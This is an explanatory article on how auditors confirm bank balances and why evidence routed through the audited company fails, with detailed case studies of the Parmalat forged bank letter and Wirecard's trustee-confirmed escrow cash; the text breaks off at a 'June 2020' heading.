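# Audit failures where the audited company supplied the confirming evidence

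## How auditors confirm a bank balance, and why the source matters

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts. The company, called the auditee, prepares the accounts. The auditor tests them and publishes an opinion, which shareholders and lenders use when they decide whether to trust the company with money. The information the auditor uses to judge whether the accounts are right is called audit evidence. Some of it comes from outsiders such as banks, and some from the auditee's own staff and files. An audit can go badly wrong when the auditor mistakes the auditee's documents for a bank's. At Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, and Wirecard, a German payments company, the evidence for billions in cash was forged or came through people with ties to the company. At Enron, an American energy trader, the auditor saw real transactions but said it had not seen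 the terms that changed their meaning.

An auditor's check is easiest to follow for cash in a bank. The bank keeps its own record of the balance, and in principle the auditor only has to ask the bank for it.

### What an auditor certifies

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies and writes the rules for their work. Under its *AS 1000*, on auditors' general duties, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole give a fair picture, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. An error is material if it is big or important enough to sway an investor. A clean opinion therefore does not guarantee that every figure is correct or that the business is sound.

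The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the chance of giving a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong, to an appropriately low level. The definition gives no percentage, but it covers deliberate lies as well as mistakes. The chief accountant's office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, repeated this point in October 2022 in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*.

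Management prepares the financial statements, so an audit tests management's own claims. The PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, rules out relying on questions to company staff alone. An honest finance director and a lying one would both say the money is in the bank, so the auditor needs evidence that would be different if the director were lying.

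### The procedure, step by step

A confirmation is an outside party's reply to an auditor's question about a balance or a contract. It is direct if the request and reply pass between the auditor and the outside party without going through the audited company. Suppose a company reports $50 million in one bank account at 31 December. Confirming that balance takes several steps, and the company can influence each of them. The auditor chooses the account, finds the bank's address, obtains the company's permission for the bank to answer, sends the request, receives the reply, checks who sent it, and resolves any difference between the bank's figure and the company's.

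Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the US standard on confirmation, the auditor chooses which accounts to confirm. In the release that accompanied it, the PCAOB (2023) gave examples of what the auditor might choose, such as accounts above a certain size, accounts with many transactions, accounts opened or closed during the year, or all accounts. But the auditor normally chooses from a list taken from the auditee's books. Managers can also steer the choice. They may tell the auditor that an outside party is unlikely to answer when, in the PCAOB's example, they want to hide how much the company owes it. Or they may refuse to let the auditor send the request. The *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), a draft rule from the British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), notes that a common reason for refusing is a legal dispute or negotiation with the outside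 party. It would have the auditor look for evidence that the reason is real.

The auditor next needs an address for the request. The auditee typically supplies it, according to the PCAOB, and some auditors then compare it with the postal address or email domain on the bank's own website. An auditor who skips this check can end up sending the request to a mailbox that the auditee controls. In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance (2024) publishes a list of where each bank accepts audit requests; NatWest, for example, accepts them through the online service Confirmation.com, by post or by email. *Bank reports for audit purposes points to remember*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), advises auditors to consult the list every time, partly because a misdirected request can take four or five working days to reach the right desk. The list is a small example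 of an independent channel, meaning a source of evidence, and a route for it, that the auditee cannot write, alter or replace.

Address checks make a false bank confirmation harder to arrange. One respondent to the PCAOB's consultation objected that they would not deter anyone intent on deceiving an auditor, and that may well be true. But when the request goes to the bank's real address, a fraudster needs an accomplice at the bank or a way to intercept the mail, and both are harder to get than a rented mailbox. Still, the PCAOB warns that staff at an outside firm may give in to pressure from the auditee's managers if the auditee is that firm's only customer or a very large one.

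Banks keep their customers' affairs confidential, so the audited company has to authorise the bank to answer the auditor. In Britain it signs an "authority to disclose". The ICAEW explains that this must be signed under the same mandate as the company's cheques and must cover each legal entity. The authority normally stays in force from year to year, though some banks, including Nationwide according to UK Finance's list, want a new one with each request. An Australian specimen letter reproduced by the software firm MyWorkpapers permits the bank to give the auditor any information about all of the customer's accounts and dealings. A company can refuse to sign such a letter, stall, or sign for two subsidiaries and leave out a third. This power is unavoidable, but the auditor can see the company using it because the permission is missing, a warning that a forged reply doesn't provide.

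The auditor then sends the request without help from the company's staff. The PCAOB applies this rule to the company's internal auditors too, who may assist with other parts of an audit but may not select the items, send the requests or receive the replies. A treasurer who is given the letter to post could send it somewhere other than the bank, or keep it and write the reply himself. PCAOB inspectors have found audits in which company personnel helped to send or receive confirmations. If the request states the $50 million and asks the bank to agree, a clerk may sign it without checking the ledger. A form that leaves the amount blank makes the clerk look it up, but gets fewer replies because it is more work.

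The bank should reply directly to the auditor. If the reply goes to the auditee instead, the PCAOB wants the auditor to ask the bank to send it again, and an answer by telephone alone does not count as a reply. If the bank doesn't respond, the auditor follows up and, if that fails, turns to other evidence. This gives the auditee a second chance to influence the evidence, since it can offer its own documents in place of the bank's reply. The FRC's suggestions for an unanswered request include reviewing online banking or bank statements and visiting the bank with management. On such a visit, dishonest managers could choose the branch and introduce the auditor to the staff. The PCAOB gives a narrower example, in which the auditor views the account on the bank's own secure website.

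When an auditor receives a confirmation letter, they have to consider who wrote it. The PCAOB names three warning signs: the reply comes from a different address than the one on the request, it lacks a signature or other identification, or nothing in it shows that the sender saw the request. These signs can expose careless forgeries, but a careful forger can make the letter look genuine, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in document authentication. The FRC suggests telephoning the respondent to ask whether the reply is genuine. That is a better test, as long as the auditor gets the phone number from a source other than the letter or the audited company.

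Last, the figures may disagree. Say the company's books show $50 million and the bank reports $48 million. There may be an innocent reason, such as a $2 million payment that the company booked on 31 December and the bank received on 2 January. The PCAOB gives a similar example in which a company's books show a $20,000 invoice but the customer confirms only $18,000, because it had overpaid another invoice and deducted the surplus from this one. Before accepting such an explanation, the auditor should generally look at outside evidence, but that evidence may include documents that the company itself received from outside. The company can therefore supply both the explanation and the documents that support it.

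### Existence and completeness

If all seven steps go well and the bank confirms the $50 million, the auditor has good evidence of existence, which in the PCAOB's terms means that the company's assets and liabilities are real at a given date. Completeness is a separate question about whether the accounts include everything that belongs in them. Inventing cash to look rich is a failure of existence. If a company leaves out a loan to look free of debt, its accounts are incomplete, even though every figure that remains in them may be true.

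Confirmation works less well against omissions. An auditor can ask a bank an open question about loans, credit lines and guarantees as well as the cash balance, and the PCAOB tells auditors to consider doing so. But the auditor can only ask banks that the company has disclosed or that the auditor has found some other way. After £20 million of unknown borrowings came to light at the café chain Patisserie Valerie, Insight Training, a British firm that runs courses for auditors, said that directors who want to hide their dealings with a bank will surely use one they have not disclosed.

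Banks can also limit what auditors are able to ask by requiring account details first. CPA Ireland's *TR 09 2016 Bank reports for Audit Purposes* (2016) states that Irish banks do not process audit requests without an account number and a sort code, so an auditor must already know of at least one account before making a request. In Accountancy Age's *Auditors press for bank haste*, Gareth Jones, then a director at the accountants Chantrey Vellacott, complained that British banks' practice of asking auditors for their clients' account details "defeats the purpose of the request". Electronic links do not solve this problem by themselves. The FRC cautions that a software connection to a third party's records may show that a figure is accurate without providing evidence that the set of figures is complete.

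The third question, which auditors call rights and obligations, is whether the company has the right to spend the money. The $50 million may exist but be pledged as security for someone else's loan. A letter that confirms only the amount would not reveal this either.

### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors rank evidence roughly by where a document comes from and who has handled it. Under the PCAOB's general rules, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. For a bank balance, the order is:

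| Kind of evidence | Example | How an auditee could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| External and direct | The bank answers the auditor's own request at the auditor's own address | Intercept the exchange, supply a false address, or recruit someone at the bank |
| External, but handed over by the auditee | The treasurer emails the auditor a bank statement | Edit the file, or make one up |
| Internal | The auditee's cash ledger | Enter a different number |

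The middle row causes the most trouble. A bank statement from the treasurer's inbox carries the bank's logo and looks like outside evidence, but the company held it before the auditor did. The PCAOB recently tightened its rule for such electronic documents. The auditor must now find out where the company got the information and how it received and stored it, then test either whether anyone at the company changed the information or the company's controls over it. According to the PCAOB (2025), the rule applies to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies with calendar-year accounts it first applies to audits of their 2026 accounts.

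The ranking is a rule of thumb, and some auditors dislike how highly it places confirmation letters. One commenter on the PCAOB's draft complained that the board treated third-party confirmations as "first best" evidence whatever the circumstances. The board partly gave way and reworded the passage to emphasize the source of the evidence rather than the procedure. This seems right, because a confirmation letter's value comes from how hard it is to obtain one when the money is not there.

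### The same point in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes that last sentence exact. Write P for probability, "false" for a balance that does not exist as reported, "true" for one that does, and "document" for the arrival of a paper that confirms it. Then:

P(false, given the document) = P(document if false) × P(false) ÷ (P(document if false) × P(false) + P(document if true) × P(true))

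The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The PCAOB found only limited data and research on the confirmation process. Suppose that 2% of reported balances are false, and that a true balance yields a confirming document 98% of the time, with the rest lost in the post or at the bank. Out of 10,000 balances, 200 are false and 9,800 are true, and the true ones yield 9,604 documents.

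Now suppose the auditor accepts documents from the company being audited, so a fraudster can produce one 95% of the time. The 200 false balances then yield 190 of the 9,794 documents in the auditors' files. Since 1.94% of the documents are for money that doesn't exist, receiving one barely lowers the 2% chance of a false balance that the auditor started with.

In the second case, the auditor sends the request to an address it found independently, the reply comes straight back to the auditor, and the fraudster succeeds only 5% of the time. The false balances now yield 10 of the 9,614 documents, so the chance that a documented balance is false is about 0.10%. The letters in the two cases may be identical down to the signature, but the second cuts the risk by a factor of nearly twenty, while the first barely changes it. The effect depends on the ratio between the chance of getting the document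 when the balance is false and the chance of getting it when the balance is true. That ratio is 0.97 in the first case, and at exactly 1 a document provides no evidence.

A missing reply can be informative too. With the hard-to-forge channel, 190 of the false balances and 196 of the true ones produce no document. So if the bank doesn't reply, the chance that the balance is false rises from 2% to about 49%. Accepting a statement from the auditee instead fills the gap in the file but lowers that chance only to about 48%, because a fraudster can produce such a statement 95% of the time.

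Collecting a second document strengthens weak evidence if its accuracy doesn't depend on the first's. Suppose the second document comes by a separate route on which the fraudster again succeeds only 5% of the time, whatever happened on the first. Of the 10 false balances that got past the hard channel, an average of 0.5 would also pass this second check, along with about 9,412 true ones. The chance that a balance passing both checks is false would then be about 0.005%, or roughly 1 in 19,000.

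A second document adds little assurance if the same person forges both. A forger who has already produced a bank letter with the right letterhead and a working reply address will find a second letter easy. If he succeeds with the second 95% of the time, it lowers the chance that the balance is false from 0.104% to 0.101%. If he could also produce the first 95% of the time, the second lowers the chance from 1.94% to 1.88%. If he never fails with the second, the chance rises slightly, because real banks sometimes lose a request, so a reply is a little more likely when the balance is false. The FRC makes a similar point when it warns that more replies than the auditor expected may be a sign of fraud, as may fewer.

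If a bank letter, a monthly statement and a deposit certificate all came from one office at the audited company, the auditor should count them as little more than one piece of evidence, because a single forger there could have falsified all three. Statisticians call such a forger a common cause, meaning one actor or event that corrupts several apparently separate sources at once. The PCAOB applies the same idea in its rule that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

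## Parmalat: a forged bank reply

Parmalat, the Italian dairy group, sold long-life milk in about thirty countries and employed some 36,000 people. Its founder, Calisto Tanzi, was chairman, chief executive and majority owner. The group's accounts for 2002 included €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion when the group collapsed in December 2003) of cash and securities in a nonexistent account at Bank of America in New York. According to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of the regulator's first complaint, the account was supposed to belong to Bonlat Financing Corporation, a wholly owned subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Investors who sued put the missing money at almost 40% of Parmalat's assets, the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse reports.

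### What Bonlat concealed

Parmalat was in trouble long before 2003. Investors alleged that by 1995 its South American businesses alone were losing about $320 million a year, according to the summary in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* by Kaplan (2009), the New York judge who heard the American lawsuits. The group needed new loans to cover these losses, service its old loans and replace money that Tanzi took for his family. Lenders would only keep lending if the group looked sound.

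Parmalat hid the losses in Bonlat, a company it created in 1999. Storelli describes the method in *Corporate Governance Failures*, a 2005 law review note based on press reports and executives' testimony. If a Parmalat business had lost €100 million, Parmalat would record a sale of something worthless, such as a trademark, to Bonlat for €100 million. Bonlat would then owe Parmalat that amount. But debts between members of a group cancel out when their accounts are combined, so the loss would reappear unless Bonlat had some asset from outside the group to set against its debt.

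Executives forged records of deals between Bonlat and outsiders. The best known showed Bonlat selling 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. According to the investors' complaint, a Chilean subsidiary of Parmalat did have a contract with that importer, but for about $700,000 of powdered milk a month. At that rate, the importer would have needed more than seventy years to buy $620 million of it.

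The forgery became a quarterly routine. Fausto Tonna, the chief financial officer until 2003, and Gianfranco Bocchi, an internal accountant, testified that the team first estimated how much debt Bonlat had built up. A colleague worked out what results the group wanted to report, and the team produced documents to match. The team also had to invent payments for the invented sales, since an unpaid invoice attracts more questions the older it gets. Bonlat needed a bank account to show these payments. Tonna said the choice of Bank of America was random.

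The false assets mostly hid debt. The SEC alleged in its amended complaint, *Parmalat Finanziaria, S.p.A* (2004), that Parmalat reported €6.4 billion of debt at 30 September 2003 and left out at least €7.9 billion more. To help explain the missing debt, Parmalat told American investors that it had used "excess cash balances" to buy back €2.9 billion of its own debt. The cash was imaginary, and Parmalat still owed the debt. Other false entries hid bills that customers would never pay, losses at subsidiaries, and about €350 million that went to Tanzi family businesses. Enrico Bondi, the administrator who took over the group, later put the total siphoned off at €2.3 billion.

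The auditors' failure to catch the invented cash (an existence failure) made it much easier to hide debt missing from the balance sheet (a completeness failure). For the debt, at least, there was a source outside Parmalat's control, the Bank of Italy's register of bank lending. Bondi accused Parmalat's banks of overlooking a clear mismatch between the register and the group's balance sheet. Citigroup, one of those banks, denied that the signs were obvious.

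### The letter of 6 March 2003

Bonlat's auditor was the Italian member firm of Grant Thornton, an international accounting network. Bonlat claimed to have three accounts at Bank of America and authorised the auditor to verify them. The most detailed account of what followed is American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*, written shortly after the collapse. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request to the bank, and three months later a reply turned up. It was on Bank of America stationery, carried the date 6 March 2003, and listed three balances:

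| Account in the letter | Balance |
|---|---|
| Demand deposit | $336 million |
| Securities deposit | $849 million |
| Second securities deposit | $3.54 billion |

The letter was signed in the name of Agnes Belgrave, who worked in the New York office that had supposedly received the request. She said she had never signed it. The bank said it had never received a request and that the accounts had never existed.

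The forgery took little skill. Tonna said it was done with a scanner, a computer and a printer. Just Food's *Italy Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy* cited a report in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that someone at the company had scanned the bank's logo.

It is less clear how the request was sent. American Banker could not tell whether Grant Thornton posted it or let Bonlat do so. In another version, the request went to an address belonging to a lawyer who worked for Parmalat. In that case the auditor failed to check where the letter was going, which is a different mistake from letting the company handle it.

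Courts and regulators have established that the reply was forged and that the auditor relied on it, but they have established less about the request, including who mailed it. Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, recounts in *Cassazione Penale, sez. V, 20 luglio 2011, n. 28932* (2011) that Bank of America denounced the document of 6 March as false, and that the certification of Bonlat's 2002 accounts rested on it. The SEC made the same two points in its first complaint.

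### How the truth came out

Investors had wondered for some time why Parmalat kept borrowing when it reported so much cash. On 26 February 2003 it announced a €500 million bond issue while claiming to have about €3.2 billion in cash and assets it could quickly sell. The market reacted badly and Parmalat withdrew the issue the next day. Consob, the Italian securities regulator, asked Parmalat about the cash and received detailed reassurances. It asked more questions in July, and on 22 September it used its legal powers to demand documents on the money at Bank of America. Consob sent all these requests to Parmalat, which did not answer the last of them until 10 November, again with reassurances. The bank's own records could have shown at any point whether the money existed. Bank staff also knew Parmalat, since the bank had taken its executives on a four-day tour to meet investors five months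 before the collapse.

The crisis began with another invented asset, a stake of about $500 million that Parmalat claimed to have in Epicurum, a Cayman Islands fund. On 31 October Deloitte, the group's main auditor, refused to certify Parmalat's accounts because it lacked information about the fund. Parmalat promised to cash in the stake. On 8 December it admitted that it had not managed to, and it failed to repay a €150 million bond due that day.

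On 8 December, according to the Corte di Cassazione, Tanzi privately told his friend Luciano Silingardi that the Epicurum money did not exist and that the group had no other cash to draw on. The next day he and his son met a New York investment firm to discuss a possible buyout. The SEC alleged that when someone mentioned Parmalat's large cash balance, the son replied that the cash was not there and that the company had only €500 million. On 10 December Tanzi met the chairman of Consob and reassured him again.

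Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton finally asked Bank of America about the account, and the bank replied that Bonlat did not have one. Published dates for this reply span more than a month. The CFO's *Parmalat* says the bank warned Grant Thornton about the document as early as November 2003. Storelli dates the bank's fax to 9 December in one passage and the exchange to 19 December in another. The Corte di Cassazione's judgment gives 19 December in its narrative of the collapse and 17 December in its history of the proceedings.

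The best-supported date for the bank's reply is 17 December. Parmalat's statement, as the American magazine CFO reported it at the time, put both the auditor's request and the bank's reply on that day, which matches the court's history of the proceedings. Parmalat made the news public on 19 December, and Consob alerted prosecutors in Milan the same day, so later writers could easily have given the letter that date. The evidence for 9 December is weaker. The judgment offers some support for it, since it describes the bank's denial as prompting Consob to summon Tanzi, who met the chairman on the 10th. But it also dates the denial to the 19th, which is too late to have led to that meeting.

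Parmalat filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 December. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Bondi brought in to examine the books, found €14.3 billion of net debt, almost eight times the figure Parmalat had declared.

### Two auditors

Italian law required a listed company to change its auditor every nine years. Grant Thornton reached that limit in 1999, and Deloitte's Italian firm replaced it as the group's chief auditor. Grant Thornton stayed on at most of the offshore subsidiaries, including Bonlat. Luciano Del Soldato, a later chief financial officer, testified that Parmalat had created Bonlat that year on the advice of two Grant Thornton partners, to replace older companies that served the same purpose. The law was meant to have a new auditor examine the accounts, but Parmalat could keep the worst of them with the old one. Italy tried to address this weakness in its 2005 reform.

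Deloitte relied heavily on Grant Thornton's work when it certified the whole group's accounts. To Deloitte, that work looked like independent evidence, but it was worth much less if someone at Grant Thornton was helping the client. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Crac Parmalat le istituzioni non hanno controllato*, Italy's highest court found that Maurizio Bianchi, a partner at Grant Thornton's Italian firm, had stopped acting as a controller and begun suggesting the shrewdest ways to get round the new auditors' checks.

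Grant Thornton said in its defence that Parmalat had deceived it. The international network expelled its Italian firm, which renamed itself Italaudit. Tonna and Bocchi testified that the partners knew the truth, but their word alone would prove little because executives on trial have an obvious motive to spread the blame. The ruling on Bianchi is much stronger evidence, though it doesn't establish whether the rest of the audit staff knew.

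Deloitte had a better case, because its refusal to certify the accounts in October 2003 helped expose the fraud. But Deloitte offices in other countries had warned its Italian firm several times about transactions involving Bonlat and other offshore companies. Storelli, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the Italian firm did not investigate further and worried that Parmalat might drop it as auditor if it raised the alarm.

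Deloitte's international organisation also argued that it was not liable for the Italian firm, because each national firm was legally separate. Against this, Kaplan noted that the organisation set audit methods and even software for its members, that the members checked each other's work, and that its chief executive wanted clients to get "consistent seamless service across national boundaries". Deloitte's defence would also mean that nobody outside Italy had the authority to make the Italian partners follow up their colleagues' warnings, which were ignored.

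### How the cases ended

In December 2008 a Milan court sentenced Tanzi to ten years in prison for market manipulation, obstructing Consob and his part in false audit reports. It fined Grant Thornton's former Italian firm €240,000. L'Unità (2008) reported that the court acquitted Bank of America and its managers and ordered Tanzi to pay the bank €80,000. In 2010 an appeal court also convicted Giovanni Bonici, who ran Bonlat. The following year Italy's highest court reduced Tanzi's sentence and sent Bonici's case back to the appeal court, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Parmalat ridotta pena Tanzi carcere*. Some of the people closest to the forgeries received shorter sentences. Tonna received two and a half years in June 2005, the longest of eleven sentences a Milan judge handed down that day, and Bocchi accepted one year in a plea bargain.

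In a separate Milan trial, prosecutors sought to confiscate nearly €120 million from Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley. The defense lawyers said the banks were unwitting tools of the fraud. The judges agreed and acquitted all four of market manipulation in April 2011 (l'Unità, 2011).

Bondi sued Bank of America and the auditors in the United States. He sought $10 billion from the bank, accusing it of helping Parmalat's managers loot the company, and the bank countersued for fraud. JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement* (2009) reported that the bank agreed to pay $100 million, partly in cash, in a deal that ended both claims.

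That September Kaplan dismissed three other suits against Bank of America and Grant Thornton. He relied on a doctrine called *in pari delicto*. SEC Actions' *Claims Against Auditors and Bank Dismissed in Parmalat* explains that under this doctrine courts refuse to help a wrongdoer escape the consequences of its own acts. Bondi argued that the company was a victim because its managers had stolen from it. Kaplan replied, in a passage that Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed* quotes, that the managers had also raised money that the company spent on its own business. When managers commit a fraud partly for the company's benefit, the doctrine may prevent the company from suing the auditor who missed it, even after new people have taken charge.

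Bank of America's victory over one Parmalat subsidiary survived an appeal in 2011. In the case against Grant Thornton, however, the appeals court held that the federal court should have left the dispute to a state court, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds District Court Must Mandatorily Abstain from Deciding Parmalat State* explains. Kaplan sent the case to Illinois in November 2012 so that it could return to state court, according to Justia's *Bondi v. Grant Thornton International*. The investors settled their class actions.

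### Where the check broke

Grant Thornton's file on Bonlat contained the kind of evidence an auditor wants, a written reply in the name of a large American bank. But the auditor had lost control of how its request was delivered. Whether the request went through Bonlat's own post or to a Parmalat lawyer's address, managers could write the answer themselves. The founder of the American broker Peregrine later did something similar by intercepting letters meant for his bank. Bianchi's role also raises the possibility that someone at the auditor did not want the request to reach the bank.

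In December 2003 Grant Thornton asked Bank of America about the account again, this time with Consob waiting for the result. The request reached the bank, and if 17 December is the right date, the auditor received a true answer the same day.

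## Wirecard: a trustee between the auditor and the bank

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On 18 June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia, and it collapsed a week later. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

Parmalat's auditor had a letter in the name of a bank, but for the years 2016 to 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY Germany, relied on letters from a trustee, an outside firm that claimed to be holding Wirecard's money at a bank. Even if EY had controlled every step of that correspondence, it would have learned only what the trustee claimed.

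### Why the profits sat in escrow

When a shopper pays by card, a company called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. Wirecard owned a bank that did this. Wirecard also reported a second business, third-party acquiring, in which it found and looked after merchants while outside partners processed the payments. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, written in 2021 for a committee of the German parliament, treats the two as separate business models. The news agency dpa's *Wirecard-Prozess* explains that most of the third-party business supposedly ran through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines.

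Wirecard's profits depended on these partners. In 2019 the Financial Times published figures from an internal spreadsheet in which the three accounted for just over half of Wirecard's 2016 revenue and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees management, later asked the accounting firm KPMG to examine the books. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) likewise attributes the "lion's share" of the group's operating profit to the subsidiaries that worked with the partners.

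Suppose merchants paid €10 million in fees in one quarter and the partner's commission was €6 million. Wirecard would record €10 million of revenue, €6 million of costs and €4 million owed by the partner. In an ordinary business, the partner would pay the €4 million into Wirecard's bank account, and the bank statement would show whether the money had arrived.

Most of the partners' money supposedly went to the trustee instead. Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, for example when a cardholder reversed a payment or a card network imposed a penalty. According to the contracts, Wirecard backed this promise with cash in escrow accounts, which the trustee managed. One of the three partners withheld money as its security in 2016 and 2017 and switched to escrow in 2018. The deposits grew roughly in line with the revenue from the partners, as security for a growing business would.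 The arrangement also allowed Wirecard to report large profits without the money reaching its own accounts.

Wirecard counted the escrow money as cash. KPMG doubted that this was correct even if the money existed, because accounting rules require cash to be available at any time without penalty. In 2016 Wirecard would have needed a partner's consent to withdraw it. In later years, Wirecard would have had to put up other security, which it may not have had, to withdraw more than an agreed amount. Confirming a balance does not establish the company's right to withdraw it. In a draft opinion that Wirecard handed over shortly before KPMG finished, a consulting firm found nothing wrong with the treatment in 2017 and 2018.

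### What EY relied on

KPMG's report describes the documents that supported the third-party business from 2016 to 2018, several of which EY had used in its audits. Nearly all came from the trustee, the partners or Wirecard itself.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What KPMG wanted but did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Letters confirming the escrow balances | The trustee | Statements or confirmations from the bank |
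| Quarterly statements of fees, and confirmations of year-end debts | The partners | The underlying card transactions and the merchants' contracts |
| Screenshots of transaction volumes, with minutes of quarterly meetings | The partners and Wirecard | Access to the partners' databases |

In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY had failed for three years to check the balances directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, the newspaper said.

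The trustee's letters were weaker evidence than they looked because of the way Wirecard kept its books. Wirecard did not record individual payments into the escrow accounts. Each quarter the trustee sent a letter with one balance for each Wirecard company, and Wirecard adjusted its books to match. KPMG found no discrepancies between the booked amounts and the balances that the trustee confirmed to EY. Discrepancies were very unlikely because both sets of figures came from the trustee, so the match was not independent evidence that the balances were correct.

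The partners' confirmations had a similar flaw. The partners emailed Wirecard their statements, Wirecard used them to book revenue, and at the end of the year the partners confirmed to the auditor what they owed. A partner's reply was good evidence only if the partner was honest, because one that had invented the transactions would have given the same reply by repeating its own figures.

Wirecard said its staff had compared the statements with data on the partners' payment platforms, tolerated differences of up to 5%, discussed any differences at quarterly meetings and put screenshots in the minutes. When KPMG asked for the minutes from 2016 and 2017, Wirecard replied that there were no formal ones for those years because staff had checked the figures on screen with the partners. On 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG's report, EY supplied minutes for both years. KPMG did not explain the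 contradiction, and it had stopped checking whether newly delivered documents were authentic.

### KPMG's inquiry

The Financial Times had tried a more independent check by contacting the supposed customers. Internal documents listed 34 businesses whose payments had passed through the Dubai partner. In October 2019 the newspaper reported that eight had shut down by the time they appeared in Wirecard's figures for 2017, and that another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels, each covering hundreds of real merchants.

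KPMG could not test this explanation for 2016 to 2018, because nobody gave it a key linking the labels to customers. Its own research suggested that seven of the eight companies might have closed or stopped trading. Wirecard did provide a key for 2019, and KPMG found 32 of the 33 companies in official registers. At the remaining company's address, it found a cosmetics importer with a nearly identical name. But registration only shows that a company exists, and only the company or its bank could show that it was a customer.

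Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October 2019. The trustee ended its contract with Wirecard in the last quarter of that year, and KPMG heard that it had stopped answering requests. KPMG's report contains no evidence that the inquiry caused the trustee to leave. KPMG considered statements or confirmations from the trustee's bank "absolutely necessary" but never received any for 2016 to 2018.

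Wirecard also postponed interviews, delivered some documents months late and supplied almost everything as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. KPMG found no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the trustee's reliability before appointing it, and Wirecard had no annual accounts for the trustee, which supposedly held much of the company's money.

KPMG then used Wirecard Bank's statements to verify that two of the partners had paid €85 million into accounts there between 2016 and 2018. Another €1 billion or so had supposedly gone into escrow, but the only evidence for it was the trustee's letters. By these figures, KPMG could trace less than 8% of the partners' payments to a bank statement.

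Even the €85 million was not fully independent evidence, because Wirecard owned Wirecard Bank. In 2018 Wirecard also gave the same two partners unsecured credit lines totalling €250 million. KPMG did not allege that the partners paid Wirecard with Wirecard's own money, but anyone checking whether the partners had earned the €85 million would have had to trace its source as well as its arrival.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenues from the three partners existed and were correct. It blamed Wirecard's poor internal organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. This conclusion accurately reflected the evidence but left investors without a clear answer. The absence of bank statements for €1 billion was itself a warning, like a missing reply in the earlier calculation.

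KPMG was conducting a forensic investigation rather than repeating the audit. It explained that such an investigation can require more than an audit does and may trace transactions back to their origin. KPMG's refusal to accept the trustee's letters therefore doesn't by itself prove that EY broke audit rules by accepting them.

### The Philippine bank letters

An Asian law firm replaced the first trustee on that trustee's recommendation. Wirecard's board did not formally appoint the new trustee until 20 February 2020, although the transfer had taken place in late 2019. KPMG saw no sign that anyone had considered an alternative or checked the law firm's reliability. The balances had supposedly moved to accounts at two other banks, this time in the Philippines.

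According to the copies of bank statements that KPMG received, the new accounts opened in December 2019 with deposits of €1,000 each, and the large sums arrived on 16 December. Because of the move, even a genuine statement from these banks could have shown only that the money was there at the end of 2019, not whether card payments between 2016 and 2018 had produced it.

KPMG received the first bank's statements on 19 February and the second bank's on 5 March. Both sets of statements listed the new trustee as the account holder and did not mention Wirecard. In December Wirecard had told the Financial Times that its trust accounts were "held in the name of Wirecard" and that it could access the money at any time.

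Support for Wirecard's claim to the money came over the following weeks. On 4 March KPMG's investigators visited the banks, and a branch employee at one of them said the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard. The same day, Wirecard's management signed a letter to KPMG about the escrow accounts. EY then passed on scans of confirmations dated 16 and 17 March, in which both banks apparently named Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners (the parties entitled to the money).

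The confirmations contained one small discrepancy. The second bank confirmed a balance on each account that was €1,000 lower than the statements implied. KPMG was told that the new trustee had paid in the first €1,000 when it opened each account, and that the bank had left this money out because it did not belong to Wirecard. The explanation was plausible, and resolving such a discrepancy can make an auditor more confident in the documents, but the explanation helped only if the statements and the confirmations were both genuine.

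KPMG did not accept the confirmations as conclusive. It asked for replies directly from the banks' "neutral offices", the departments responsible for such inquiries. Someone who wants a false answer would find it harder to recruit whoever happens to handle the request at head office than to find a willing employee at a branch. KPMG heard that the coronavirus had delayed the replies, and it published its report without them.

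In 2019 Wirecard had moved the third-party business to its own platform, and on 15 April 2020 KPMG received more than 200 million records of card transactions from December 2019, covering 863 merchant accounts. KPMG compared the totals with the partners' statements for that month and found differences of no more than 0.017%. At this interim stage, it reported that it had found nothing to raise significant doubts about whether the data were authentic. It also warned that its analysis was unfinished and that one month could not prove the revenue of the whole year or of earlier years.

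With the platform, KPMG no longer needed the partners to hand over data, but the company under suspicion now controlled the records. The records could therefore have matched the partners' statements because one person had made up both. KPMG had planned next to test the data against evidence from outside the platform by comparing the statements with payments into the trust accounts and asking a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions.

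### June 2020

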